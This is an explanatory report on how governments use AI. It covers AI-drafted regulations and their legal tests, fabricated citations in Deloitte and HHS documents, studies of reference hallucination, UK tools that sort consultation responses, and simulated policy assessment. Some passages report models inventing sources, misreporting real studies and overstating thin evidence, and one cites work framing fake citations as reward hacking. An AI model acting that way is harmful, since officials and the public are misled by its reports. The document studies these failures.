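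Elected politicians have used chatbots on a smaller scale. In January 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill to regulate generative AI that he had drafted with ChatGPT. Later that year Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before Rosário revealed that he had used ChatGPT, so members could not take this into account when they voted. The episode shows that a chatbot can write a short, uncontroversial law that legislators will accept.

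### Announced and measured savings

The best-known figures for time savings are targets, forecasts or officials' statements.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes for a draft | DOT's general counsel | Generating text, without checking it | An expectation |
| 30 days to a draft ready for OIRA | DOT's general counsel | The stages before White House review | A target |
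| 80 to 90 per cent of the writing | DOT's presenter | Drafting | A remark that an attendee recalled |
| 36 hours cut to 2.4 | DOGE | Repealing one section | A projection from a doubtful baseline |
| Up to 70 per cent faster | UAE government | Lawmaking | A forecast at the launch |
| 18 months cut to 18 weeks | DOT's deputy secretary | Software, not rules | A reported result, with no published method |

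None of these figures compares finished rules written with and without AI. A fair test would time similar rules from the first idea until the final version had survived any challenge in court, and would count the hours staff spent checking. DOGE's count of 1,083 decisions measures output, and nobody has reported how many led to a valid repeal.

### The legal test

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give reasons for their rules, and courts must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, *State Farm* (1983), arose when a Department of Transportation agency repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained why. A rule is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts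 its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to reflect expert judgment.

Ascher and Lewis match these failures to known weaknesses of language models. A model may leave out or misstate evidence if it cannot handle a long administrative record, play down an important consideration if the prompt is leading, or invent facts. A court would treat such errors the same way whether a person or a machine made them.

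Ascher and Lewis go further, arguing that the act requires people to do some of the reasoning. Courts already expect an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its methods. By analogy, an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose and prompted the model and validated the output. The analogy is strongest where the model supplies part of the reasoning, because there is less to explain if officials have already worked out the policy and the model only puts it into words.

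DOGE's plan would be hard to defend on either view. It allotted 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated repeal proposal and 0.01 seconds of review per public comment. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 comments would take less than 17 minutes. Ascher and Lewis think that an agency that approved drafts this way would abandon its duty to deliberate. They also suggest that an AI system could be prompted so that it cannot change its conclusion, however good the comments are. The law disqualifies officials with an "unalterably closed mind", but as far as they know, no challenger has met that standard. Ascher acknowledges in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) that their broader argument is also untested.

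Another contributor to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, replies that the traditional process is less deliberative than this suggests. Agencies largely settle a rule before they invite comments, many commenters write mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit, and contractors often read and summarise the comments. AI would let agencies delegate the same work faster and on a larger scale. But contractors are a doubtful precedent. Dooling and Potter found in *Regulatory Body Shops* that relying on them to help write rules already threatened the quality of agencies' reasoning and could leave agencies unable to do the work themselves.

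Enforcing any duty specific to AI would be difficult. A challenger has to know which rules AI helped to write, and Dooling points out that AI-generated text can pass undetected. Courts also assume that officials did their work properly unless someone shows otherwise (the presumption of regularity). DOT's routine destruction of prompts could make it harder to show that officials didn't. The legal organisation Democracy Forward has sued four agencies for records about AI and deregulation. Ascher proposes that members of the public ask about AI in their comments on a rule, because the agency probably has to give a reasoned response to legal and policy arguments for disclosure.

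### Which drafting tasks suit a model

Ascher's essay on first principles compares a model to a diligent junior employee who can review the literature, explain a legal concept, set out competing views, argue against a proposal and improve the prose of a preamble. Silver adds that a model can also draft the reports that the CFPB must write after consulting small businesses, which follow a template and contain little analysis. He does not think AI can replace the bargaining between an agency's offices and leaders, or supply what experienced staff know but have never written down.

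For the harder cases, Ascher asks whether someone can verify the AI's answer with less effort than doing the work from scratch. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule complies with one court decision by reading that decision. Checking that the rule is consistent with all the relevant precedents takes about as much research as answering the question without AI. By this test, an agency can delegate a lot of work to AI in small pieces, but not most of a rulemaking at once.

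The test also limits how much an agency can produce. If a model writes a 300-page rule in 20 minutes and a specialist can check ten pages an hour, the check takes 30 hours, or 90 times as long as the writing. Doubling the model's speed would save only ten minutes. Ascher therefore wants human capacity for review to set the rate at which agencies use AI. An agency that uses AI to put out many more rules after losing 100 lawyers is increasing its output while its capacity for review shrinks.

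Human drafts contain errors too, and senior officials have always signed documents that they did not write and could not check line by line. Ascher agrees that none of the risks is entirely new, and his comparison with junior staff relies on that point. AI drafts should be compared with the drafts that tired, overworked officials actually produce. Some of the criticism may also be out of date, since models keep improving. If METR's time horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months, it has doubled about three times since the demonstration at DOT. Silver admits that his doubts might be obsolete within six months.

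Better models would make fewer errors, but AI's progress in writing software may not carry over fully to writing regulations. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, while an agency may not learn that its reasoning was faulty until a court rules years later. Some objections would remain even if the models were accurate. Dooling sees many good uses for AI in government but holds that it cannot make decisions that depend on values, and that having a "human in the loop" approve its work is not enough for an important rule.

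Agencies could settle part of the dispute by experiment. Ascher suggests having models summarise the comments from past rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. Agencies could also have models draft whole rules, and ask reviewers to compare these with the agency's versions without knowing which came from the model. They would need to use rules published after the model's training ended, since otherwise the model might repeat text from its training data.

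## Fabricated citations and errors in official reports

Governments also rely on non-binding reports, such as reviews of a welfare system or a health workforce, which departments write themselves or buy from consultants. Opponents can seldom challenge these reports in court as they can regulations. Readers depend on the references to trace the reports' claims. Since 2025, readers have found fabricated citations in several official documents, which refer to sources that do not exist or do not contain what the document attributes to them.

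A fabricated citation can take three forms. The source may not exist. It may exist but contain nothing like the finding the report credits to it. Or the report may attribute invented words to a real person, which is especially misleading because readers take quoted words to be exact. Anyone with a library catalogue can detect a nonexistent source in minutes, but detecting a misreported one requires reading it. Most published error rates count only nonexistent sources.

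### Why language models invent references

A language model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by adding a likely continuation. References follow a regular pattern of surnames, a year, a title made of the topic's usual words, and a journal in the right field. A model that has seen millions of them can produce a convincing one on almost any topic. Whether the reference is real depends on whether the model learned that source in training, and it often has not learned obscure ones.

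The mistakes fit this explanation. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed a reference from each of 69 passages in medical papers and asked models to supply it. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was correct 97 per cent of the time but the author list only 52 per cent. In the incorrect lists, the model typically kept the real first author and invented the others. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with an identifier belonging to an orthodontics paper. A model can predict much of a title from the subject, but not an identifier, which is arbitrary. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Yin audited 111 million references in scientific papers and found that the invented ones disproportionately credited scholars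 who were already prominent, perhaps because their names are the most likely to come next.

Training may also encourage models to invent citations. Developers refine models by rewarding the answers that evaluators prefer, and an evaluator who does not check references will like a fake one as much as a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) contrasts this explanation with the usual one, that the model does not know the source. Both can be true, since the reward matters most when the model does not know a source. A model can instead decline the request, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for 52 per cent of the requests in the test by Topaz and colleagues, because it could not supply reliable details. Most of the other models never declined.

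In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. The sample is small, but the result suggests that departments risk more invalid references if their templates demand a source for every statement.

Retrieval reduces fabricated citations because the model can copy references from the documents it retrieves. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested this with questions about Thai law and checked every section the models cited against the statute book. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations. Some small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still invented around a fifth of theirs because they rarely or never used the tool.

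Software can also check references after the model has written them. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) looked up each reference in four scholarly databases and accepted a match if the titles were at least 90 per cent similar, the author lists at least 50 per cent similar, and the first author's surname identical. The paper warns that a failed search does not prove that a source does not exist. This matters for official reports, which cite court files and departmental papers that scholarly databases may not cover. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used automatic checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers.

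### Deloitte's reports for Australia and Newfoundland

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to review its use of automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the 237-page report and noticed a book credited to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He found up to 20 errors in the report, including references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a federal judge, according to Newsday (2025).

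The report was dated 4 July 2025, and the Australian Financial Review broke the story in late August (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). In early October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service, in writing the report. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

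The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page report on its health workforce, which the province released in May 2025. In November the Independent, a news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist, some of them credited to researchers who had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, told the outlet that she had worked with only three of the six people named as her co-authors. One would expect this mix of real collaborators and strangers from an AI model that combines likely names.

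Deloitte Canada admitted more about the citations than Deloitte Australia had. It promised corrections and said that staff had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of research citations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). When the story came out, nobody had announced a refund, and the uncorrected report was still on the government's website.

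Other cases followed in 2026. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collected five in which AI-generated text or citations had slipped into official or quasi-official documents and embarrassed governments, including South Africa's. Investigators also found that a 2025 paper on the benefits of AI from KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm, was full of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* (Moon, 2026) describes KPMG's paper as a company publication, so its errors were less serious than errors in advice a government had paid for, but governments hire the same firms.

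### The ruling on teen pregnancy grants

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the conditions for grants under its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. Every recipient would have to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body functions. Two counties, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland and the sex education group SIECUS sued in July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked the seven citations on body literacy in the funding notices and reported the results in a sworn declaration. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) sets out what she found:

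- Two of the articles did not exist.
- Three had real authors but named journals that had never published them. The authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, and these did not support HHS's claims. One, cited on adolescents' sexual decisions, was about infection rates among adults with several partners.
- The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two.

On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper, of the federal district court in Washington, called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred the use of AI from the kind of error. That is reasonable evidence, but weaker than Deloitte's disclosures, because a careless person can also attach the wrong journal to an article.

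Cooper accepted that HHS could form its own views on teen pregnancy, but held that the Administrative Procedure Act did not let it impose grant conditions that were unreasonable, unexplained or contrary to what Congress intended. The ruling did not depend on who or what had written the footnotes. The programme's statute reserves 75 per cent of the money for copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective. HHS applied the body literacy requirement to that money too, even though the evidence it needed probably did not exist. Its own notice conceded that the country had almost no standards for teaching the subject. By 1 September HHS had not appealed.

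A legal scholar, a local news outlet and an opposing lawyer found the errors in these three cases. All were outsiders with specialist knowledge or a reason to look. Many official reports never get such a reader, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

### Deloitte's defence

Deloitte defended its reports in much the same way in both countries. In a note in the Australian report, it said the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". The department agreed that the substance was intact and the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte Canada said that it stood firmly behind its recommendations and that the corrections did not affect its findings.

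This defence can be right. A consultant who inspects a computer system learns things that are in no academic paper, and a bad footnote in a background chapter does not change them. In other cases, a real source may support the same statement, so only the reference is wrong. One way to test the defence is to delete the source and ask whether a reader still has good reason to believe the conclusion. If not, the argument depended partly on the citation, and the writer must find a real source or reconsider the conclusion.

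Some of the faulty material in the Australian report probably did matter to its analysis. Deloitte corrected errors in its summary of a court case known as Amato, as well as in the references, according to the update note reproduced in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (Willison, 2025). Rudge described the report as in effect an audit of the department's legal compliance. A court's reasoning matters in such an audit. The recommendations may still be right, but the note doesn't explain why they stayed the same after Deloitte corrected the summary.

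The defence is weaker in the Canadian case, because The Independent found that the report drew on made-up papers for its conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Suppose a retention bonus costs C$10,000 per nurse, and an invented study reports that it persuades one nurse in five to stay. Each nurse retained then costs C$50,000. If the true figure is one in twenty, the cost is C$200,000, and the government might do better to spend the money on something else. Someone would then have to redo the calculation as well as correct the footnote. Deloitte's statement mentioned only corrections to citations.

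HHS could not have used Deloitte's defence for the money reserved for proven programmes, because the statute itself required the evidence.

Even if the defence is right that none of the false references affected the findings, Deloitte charged its client for references that only made the report look scholarly. Rudge thought the report cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", without anyone having read it. Readers may trust a report more when it seems to rest on a large literature, so even fake references that support no finding mislead them about how much work went into it. A better answer to critics would be to publish a list of every corrected reference, with the sentence it supported, the replacement source, and any change to the conclusion.

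### Error rates in 2026

On 28 November 2026, the *Weekend reads* roundup (2026) from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn scientific papers, carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". Earlier that month, Queen and Zou (2026) had published evidence for this view in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated 50 well-known experiments on language models with 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was a 2023 study in which 55 per cent of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely fabricated any, although some still did. Queen and Zou classify the original finding as "expired", which means that the effect has fallen to a fifth of its original size or less, in this case to a rate of at most 11 per cent.

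Other tests from the autumn of 2026 gave very different rates.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queen and Zou | Write short literature reviews | GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations |
| *NitiBench+* | Cite Thai statutes from memory | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2 per cent |
| Mobini and colleagues | List 20 references relevant to a given paper, without search | GPT-5.5 gave 12.4 per cent that matched no record at low reasoning effort and 6.8 per cent at high effort |
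| Topaz and colleagues | Supply one missing reference for a medical passage, without search | Five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent |

The tasks explain much of the difference. A model writing a literature review can choose works it knows well, and a country's main statutes appear often in legal texts. In the medical test, the model had to find a source for a particular passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself fabricated, so the model had no original to recall, although any existing paper counted as real. Their newest models dated from May 2026, and the later models in the other tests may do better. An official who asks a model to find a source for a claim already written is giving it much the same task as the medical test, and should expect more fabrication than in the literature-review tests.

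Published papers do not yet show the improvement. An audit in The Lancet found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Yin conservatively estimates that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered the scientific literature in 2025, and that moderators and journals caught only a fraction. These figures are compatible with models having improved, because papers take months to appear, more researchers now write with AI, and many use older models or do not turn on search. Official reports probably lag in the same way, especially where a department runs a small model on its own computers to protect confidential data.

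### Errors that search leaves in place

If the best models with search almost never invent a source, most of the remaining errors will come from misreporting real ones. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise one of his own studies, and Claude wrote that the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. The study analysed poems about environmental change from two community workshops and had nothing to do with memory. A check for nonexistent sources would not have caught this error, and in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) thinks he would have missed it in anyone else's work.

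Search does not prevent citation errors. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave search-equipped models fact sheets containing an outdated line and asked them to check the facts. When a model judged the sheet correctly, 1.4 per cent of its citations misrepresented the linked page, compared with 58 per cent when it judged wrongly. A reader who treats a link as proof would therefore be misled most often when the answer is wrong.

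Models also tend to overstate thin evidence. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested them on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra recognised that 98 per cent of the questions were unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers and tended to overstate what related papers had established. This is a serious weakness in policy work, where "nobody has studied this" is often the most useful thing an adviser can tell a minister. That would also have been the correct answer if HHS had asked a model for evidence on body literacy.

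Zyskind also found a partial remedy. Models recognised most of the overstatements when he had them check the full text of each cited paper separately. Building the answer from these checks and the model's own judgment raised the share of clear statements from 8 to 95 per cent. A government could use the same procedure on reports it buys, if it can obtain the full texts.

### What checking costs

Illingworth needs about two minutes to find the original source and compare it with the claim. At that rate, one person can check a report with 300 references in ten hours. That is a trivial expense on a contract worth A$440,000, so the cost of a basic check does not explain Deloitte's errors. Yet in a survey of 97 researchers cited by Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, 41.5 per cent copied reference data into their papers without checking it.

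Automatic screening speeds up reference checking but creates false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (Arnold, Camp and colleagues, 2026) screened papers on computing education, then checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. At two minutes each, the 464 checks would take about 15 hours, or half an hour for every fabrication confirmed. Its standard was conservative, so some of the references it cleared may also have been invented.

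Checking whether a study supports a claim takes longer, because the checker has to read the methods and results. If this takes 20 minutes per source, 300 sources require 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person. That would add little to a four-year rulemaking, but it would take up more than half of one person's working time in the 30 days that the US Department of Transportation allowed for a complete draft. An agency under such a deadline can assign more people, check only the citations that its main conclusions depend on, or accept the risk of errors.

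Governments could shift some of the work of checking citations to the people who write the reports. A contract could require the consultant to supply the full text of every source with the supporting passage marked. A consultant could not do this for a paper that does not exist, and the client could check a sample in an afternoon. Copyright and confidentiality would make this harder for some sources. Someone would also still have to search the literature again to find contrary studies the consultant had left out.

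## Automated policy analysis

Automated policy analysis is the use of AI to read evidence, summarise comments from real people, forecast a policy's effects and compare options. Models still misstate real studies, both when they read evidence for officials and when they write officials' reports. The other three tasks raise different problems. The British government has tested one of them, summarising public comments, on live consultations.

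### How software sorts public comments

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a sample, list the themes, and then note which themes each response mentions. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, follows much the same steps.

1. Extracting themes: the software looks for recurring points in all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes with example responses.
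2. Approving themes: policy officials merge, split, reword, add or drop themes.
3. Assigning responses: a language model reads each response and attaches every theme on the list that it finds there.
4. Checking: officials see a response beside its themes and correct them with tick boxes. A dashboard then shows how often each theme occurs.

Evaluators usually measure agreement with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

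F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer settles on A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. A perfect score is unrealistic because two careful readers often disagree about what a response means. A more useful test is whether Consult agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other.

### Agreement with human reviewers

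*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) describes the first live test of Consult, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures with about 2,000 responses. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 60 per cent of the time, and their corrections hardly altered the ranking of themes. Consult was much worse at identifying points missing from the approved list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with the reviewers' 793. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, and the reviewers later thought that most of the rest were covered by a longer list of themes that Consult had drawn up and then condensed.

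In the largest test, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Consult performed equally well on answers from people with and without disabilities.

The Department for Transport also ran a blind test of its similar tool, CAT, in which the tool and human analysts worked independently. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives an F1 score of 0.75 for that test and 0.93 for live consultations, where researchers corrected the tool's answers.

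| Test | Tool against people (F1) | People against people (F1) | Did reviewers see the tool's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation | Yes |
| Consult, water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 | Yes |
| CAT, blind test | 0.75 | Measured differently | No |
| CAT, live consultations | 0.93 | Measured differently | Yes |

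People who start from a tool's answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. This probably explains some of the gap between CAT's two scores, but the tests also used different consultations. Anchoring may have raised all the Consult scores in the table.

Another problem with the comparison in the benefits test is that it mixes two phases. The 0.710 between reviewers comes from the first phase, and Consult's 0.816 comes from the second, after officials had given more feedback on the themes. Results in the evaluation's annex suggest that the phase could make a large difference. On answers from a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86. Because its score can change this much between phases, Consult should be compared with reviewers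 in the same phase.

The government's publicity for the water test also overstates how well Consult did. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed exactly with at least one of two expert groups on 83 per cent of responses, while the groups agreed with each other on only 55 per cent. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match while each group had one. Incubator for AI's *Insights* gives fairer figures, reporting that reviewers left 64 to 69 per cent of responses unchanged. That is still higher than 55 per cent, so Consult probably assigns common themes about as well as people do.

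Finding the themes in the first place is harder. In the blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified. A theme missing from the list can't be assigned to any response, so officials have to catch the omission when they approve the list. CAT's users do this by reading a random sample, which works well for common themes and badly for rare ones. If five of 15,000 responses point out the same legal flaw, an official who reads 200 at random has about a 6.5 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. CAT therefore searches separately for rare but important points, which its developers call "golden insights". The department reports that this search found 90 per cent of them, but again the reviewers started from the tool's own list.

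These rare points matter more as officials check fewer responses. The UK government announced in 2025 that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes. The Department for Transport likewise treats a formal check of CAT's assignments as optional, and would rather staff spent their time on the list of themes and on interpreting the results. That is sensible for ranking common concerns, but an American agency that must answer significant objections, however many people raise them, would need to search the responses more thoroughly.

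### Time and money saved

In the water test, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That would be 1.6 seconds per response if they had checked them all, so they presumably checked a sample. Reviewers in the benefits test took a median of 19 seconds per answer. The government credits Consult with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but does not say by how much.

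The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses. It puts the total saving from four exercises at £0.5 million and 15,000 hours. These estimates assume that people would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously, but the department notes that this does not happen for some large consultations. In those cases, the tool gives officials a fuller analysis but saves less labour than estimated.

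The government's larger figure, a yearly saving of 75,000 days of manual analysis costing £20 million, is best read as an upper limit. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts current spending on the whole process at £20 million, so saving all of it would leave no money for human analysis. Some of that work is hard to remove. When the technology department used Consult's software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff found the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the report. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that English councils piloting a similar tool found it useful for large volumes of responses but not a replacement for officers' expertise.

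Even so, the evidence of time savings is better for comment analysis than for AI drafting. In the earlier example of a 48-month rulemaking, reading and answering comments took six months. Cutting that by 60 per cent would save 3.6 months, about the time METR's time horizon takes to double, and shorten the whole process to 44.4 months. Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and the UK government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing, according to its *Innovation and prototyping*.

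### Consistent labels that measure the wrong thing

Language models are often more consistent than people. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), GPT-5 and human coders grouped 903 survey answers by content. Agreement between groupings was scored on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. GPT-5's repeated attempts agreed with each other at 0.76, human coders with each other at 0.68, and GPT-5 with the humans at 0.61. GPT-5's agreement with itself is only weak evidence that its groupings are right.

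*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) shows that a language model can score texts consistently but inaccurately. A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is supposed to capture. The study used the European Commission's consultation on what became the AI Act, in which 348 respondents had both submitted a text and rated their own concerns from 0 to 5. The model read each text five times and scored how much concern the respondent expressed about safety and about rights, and how much importance they gave to explainable AI. The five sets of scores were almost identical, with a reliability above 0.99. Their correlation with the respondents' own ratings was only 0.18 for rights, 0.10 for explainability and 0.03 for safety, so the safety scores were almost useless as a guide to how worried respondents said they were.

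Part of the trouble was that the model assessed how prominently a text discussed safety risks, whereas the survey measured how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who brought up safety expressed some concern, so the model could not easily distinguish mild concern from strong concern.

The texts were also public documents, written to influence regulators and visible to competitors and customers. Relative to other respondents, business associations stressed AI's risks more in their submissions than in their survey answers, by a full point on a standardised scale. Public authorities did the opposite, by 0.7 points. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not claim to know why. Business associations might want to look responsible, or they might be following the conventions of such documents. Either way, an official who used the model's scores to gauge how much AI worries industry would get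 a distorted answer, and running the model again would make the official more confident in that answer without correcting it.

The survey answers are an imperfect standard too, since people are not always candid in surveys. The study covers one model and one consultation, and a human coder with the same instructions might have done no better. The study also does not show that Consult or CAT fails at its own task of recording the points people make. Problems start when officials treat the number of responses that mention a theme as a measure of how strongly the public feels about it. The Department for Transport warns against this because respondents choose to take part and do not represent the population. It advises using phrases like "a dominant view was" in preference to exact percentages.

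### Simulating rules for AI

Comparing policies is more ambitious than summarising comments, because the analyst has to estimate effects that nobody has yet observed. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried this with rules for AI itself in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They used three short stories for each of three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which were set in the United States about five years in the future. Members of the public had suggested measures against the harms, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI.

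The simulation picks a package of measures and has a language model rewrite the stories as if those measures were in force. A second model, standing in for members of the public, rates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, before and after. The package then receives a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

Harm reduction is the weighted average fall in the two ratings, with weights of 0.65 for severity and 0.35 for the number of people affected. Cost is the sum of the measures' costs, which the researchers themselves rated from 1 to 3, with a 4 for anything illegal or technically impossible. For public support, they multiplied how much people agreed with each measure by the priority people gave it, then averaged the results across the measures. The researchers put these components on a common scale and set α, β and γ to reflect what a policymaker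 cares about.

The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined into more than two billion packages, too many to test. Barnett and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random packages, combines the better ones, makes occasional random changes and repeats until the scores stop improving. The algorithm finds good packages but can miss the best one.

With equal weights, the algorithm chose only one or two measures. Against political manipulation, it chose a rule requiring technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data. When only harm reduction counted, it chose 11 measures on average, including some that the researchers had judged unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Severity fell by an average of 1.28 points on the five-point scale with equal weights and 1.76 points with harm reduction alone.

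The packages are short partly because of the formula. Every extra measure adds to the cost, but public support is averaged across the measures, so adding one that is less popular than the rest lowers it. The effects are also suspiciously large. One or two cheap measures achieved 73 per cent of the fall in severity that 11 measures did. A model that must write a story in which a rule is in force may simply write one in which the rule works, and companies will evade the rule only if the model includes that in the story.

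Barnett and colleagues compared the model's ratings of 18 stories with those of 109 US residents. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. Two Claude models gave lower ratings than the OpenAI model used in the study, but their ratings implied similar reductions in harm, so the results probably do not depend on one developer's model. These checks only cover how harmful a story seems to readers. Nobody has checked whether the chosen rules would reduce manipulation or unemployment, and no policymaker has tried the method. Barnett and colleagues present it as a way to find options worth studying further. Each run takes a couple of days and costs $60 to $180, which is cheap for that purpose, and setting the weights at least makes policymakers state their priorities.

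### Forecasts that someone can check

A forecast that gives a probability for a clearly defined event with a deadline is easier to validate than a simulated story. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

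Barnett and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models sometimes predicted the effects of experimental treatments better than human forecasters did. This is promising for agencies that run pilot schemes, but it is weak evidence that a model can forecast what a law on frontier AI would do. An experiment has a fixed treatment, a defined outcome and a comparison group, and few new laws have all three.

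Political and technological questions differ greatly in how soon anyone can score the answers.

| Question | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|
| Will the legislature pass this AI bill by June? | Within months |
| Will METR's time horizon double by a given date? | Within months, if METR keeps its method stable |
| How many incidents will developers report in a disclosure law's first year? | After about a year |
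| Will the courts uphold this rule? | Often after several years |
| Did the rule reduce harm? | After years, and only with a good comparison |
| Would a catastrophe have happened without the rule? | Probably never |

An agency could build a record of a model's accuracy on the first three kinds of question within a year or two. As with tests of AI drafting, it would need to test the model on events from after the model's training ended, or record the forecasts in advance. A good record would help the agency plan, for example when deciding which bills to prepare for. It would be weaker evidence of the model's accuracy on the later questions, which matter more when an agency chooses a rule.

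Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to score. Suppose one model estimates the yearly risk of a serious AI accident at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent. The probability of ten years without an accident would be about 90 per cent under the first estimate and 60 per cent under the second, so a decade without one would barely help an agency choose between the models.

Forecasts that compare policy options are hard to test fully. A model might predict 40 incidents with a licensing rule and 100 without it, but the government will either adopt the rule or not, so only one of the two predictions can be checked against what happens. Governments can partly get around this by introducing a rule in some places before others, which gives them a comparison but leaves the other places without the rule in the meantime.

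## Simulated publics and stakeholders

Officials often want to know how people will react to a policy before they announce it. One way to find out is to use a simulated public, in which a language model answers for many members of a population. Barnett and colleagues used a small simulated public to rate the harm in their stories.

### How to build a simulated public

The usual method has four steps, and some newer work adds a fifth.

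1. Profiles: researchers write a description, called a persona, for each simulated person, with details such as age, sex, education, region and party.
2. Answers: a language model answers a survey question as each persona would.
3. Weighting: researchers correct for an unrepresentative mix. If young people make up 10 per cent of the personas but 20 per cent of the population, each young persona's answer counts double.
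4. Aggregation: researchers add up the weighted answers to estimate how many people in the population, and in each group, would choose each option.
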